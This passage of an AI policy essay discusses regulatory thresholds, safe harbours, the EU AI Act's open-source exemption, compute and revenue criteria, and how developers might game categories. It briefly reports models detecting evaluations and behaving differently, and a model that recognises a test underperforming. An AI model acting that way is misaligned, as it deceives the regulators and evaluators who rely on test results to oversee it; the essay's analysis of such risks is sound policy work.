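A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets a stated condition. Aguirre would offer one to developers who use a safety case to persuade a regulator or an accredited auditor that the expected harm is negligible. Because the condition is about expected harm rather than design, a developer could qualify with an agent, a Scientist AI or a new kind of system. The EU has a milder version. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers can demonstrate compliance by following an approved code of practice or by other adequate means.

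Developers can produce evidence that a model is safe more easily than they can make it safe. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models detected that they were being tested and behaved differently, so good test results may be weak evidence of how a model behaves in use. A company also has less reason to look for further dangers once it has legal protection.

### The EU's exemption for open-source models

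The AI Act exempts developers of some open-source models from writing technical documentation, informing companies that build on the model, and, if they are based outside the EU, appointing a representative there. These developers must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so a developer whose open-source model crosses 10^25 FLOP of training compute both loses the exemption and takes on the systemic-risk duties.

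To qualify, a developer must publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information about its use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Officials can check most of this by reading the licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, banning commercial use or charging for access disqualifies a model, but narrow restrictions on dangerous uses may be acceptable.

inno3's *Open source and AI* objects that the definition doesn't require access to the training data, so outsiders may be unable to reproduce a supposedly open model. It warns of "open washing", in which companies advertise a model as open while restricting its use, and gives Meta's Llama as an example. The guidelines remove part of the reward for this. They disqualify licences that require extra permission above a certain number of users, and Llama's requires it above 700 million a month. Meta can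 still call the model open in its advertising, but it shouldn't get the exemption.

No published study seems to have measured whether the exemption changed what developers release. The timing suggests that it had little effect on the release of the best-known models. The duties it waives took effect in August 2025, after Meta had been releasing Llama models for more than two years and DeepSeek had released R1 under a permissive licence. Companies already had commercial reasons to publish models, such as attracting developers. The exemption also saves them only paperwork, so it is more likely to affect how they word a licence than whether they train a model.

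Any effect should therefore appear in licences. If the exemption matters, developers of models below 10^25 FLOP should have dropped disqualifying restrictions after the guidelines came out in July 2025, while developers of larger models, who can't benefit, should not have. The comparison would be imperfect because small developers may also loosen their licences to compete with one another.

Outside researchers can examine open models, and a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. But anyone with the parameters can train away an open model's safety measures, and the developer can't withdraw the model once people have downloaded it. If a company discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model, it can switch the model off.

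This risk grows even if the threshold stays the same. If training efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^25 FLOP two years from now will produce a model as capable as one that takes about 9 × 10^25 FLOP today. The exemption will then cover much more capable models, which makes it more important to test them before release. Testing would preserve most of the benefits of openness, but a small developer might find it expensive.

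### When steering is likely to work

Rarity was a good category for the Orphan Drug Act because it was close to what Congress cared about, and officials could check it against published health statistics. But firms had some say in what counted as a disease. AI categories have a similar weakness, since a developer can describe an agent as an assistant or put the part that takes actions into separate software. A category is harder to fake if officials define it by what a product can do with ordinary modifications, as Aguirre does for autonomy, or by training records that an inspector can examine.

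The reward for choosing a safer design also has to exceed what the firm gives up. Suppose a developer expects to earn $1 billion from an agent and $600 million from a system that only answers questions. Lighter regulatory duties will change its choice only if they are worth more than $400 million. The largest fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million, so an exemption from that law would persuade almost nobody. A government could make the agent's duties much heavier, but the developer might then abandon both projects or launch abroad. It could instead subsidize the safer design, as Congress subsidized orphan drugs, but some of the money would go to work that firms would have done anyway.

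Regulators also need to be able to update the line. The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 figure without a new law, whereas the 200,000-patient line has not changed since 1984. However, a firm that spends five years on a favoured design needs some confidence that the design will still be favoured at the end, and frequent changes would undermine that confidence. Regulators could let existing products keep their status for a fixed period after a change, though this would leave some risky ones under lighter rules.

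### Reducing redirection that nobody wants

A regulator can weaken the incentive to stay below a threshold by making duties rise gradually. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year above 10^26 FLOP and nothing below it. A developer that cuts a planned run from 1.1 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP saves $10 million a year. If the cost instead rose evenly on a logarithmic scale, from zero at 10^25 FLOP to $10 million at 10^27, the same cut would save about $440,000 a year.

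The drawback is that every developer between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP now has a small reason to use less compute, much as footprint standards gave carmakers one to enlarge many vehicles. Regulators would also need accurate compute figures across the whole range. Some duties can't be gradual, because a company either reports an incident or doesn't. Several small steps are easier to administer, but when Japan adopted narrower weight steps, cars clustered at the new ones.

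Using several criteria can make a rule harder to escape, depending on how lawmakers combine them. Suppose a developer could make its system less autonomous for $5 million or cut its compute below a threshold for $50 million. If the rule's heavy duties apply only to systems that meet both criteria, escaping them costs $5 million. If meeting either criterion triggers the duties, the developer must make both changes, for $55 million. The second version also burdens a larger number of harmless products, such as a simple but highly autonomous warehouse robot.

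Lawmakers could also measure compute more broadly. Aguirre would count all the computation behind a system's output, including the training of every model in the system and of any larger model that supplied training data for them. Companies could no longer stay below a threshold by splitting training compute among several models or distilling a large model into a small one. But they would need records from every supplier, and the total would include work that contributed little to the product.

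Capability tests let a regulator check directly whether a system can, for example, find serious flaws in widely used software, instead of relying on a proxy. Because they apply however a system was built, they can cover distilled models and composite systems, and they don't penalise a large model that turns out to be harmless. However, the results arrive only after the developer has paid for training. Good tests are also expensive and need regular replacement. Developers have a new incentive to cheat, since they gain if their models score badly, and a model that recognises a test may underperform without being told to.

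Rules based on the developer apply to everything a large company builds, so the company can't avoid them by shrinking one model. They can also cover models that a company uses only internally. But they put duties on a large company's harmless projects and miss dangerous ones at small companies. They also move the threshold from the product to the firm, which gives firms a reason to stay below it. French companies avoided declaring a fiftieth employee, and an AI developer near a revenue limit might delay sales or put its research in a separate company. Lawmakers can count affiliated companies together, as long as regulators can trace who controls them.

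Spending on AI research may be a better measure than revenue, because a well-funded start-up can train a powerful model before it sells anything. But a spending threshold would give companies a reason to classify research as something else, so regulators would have to audit their accounts. It would also miss a developer that reached the same capability with less money, which becomes easier as training methods improve.
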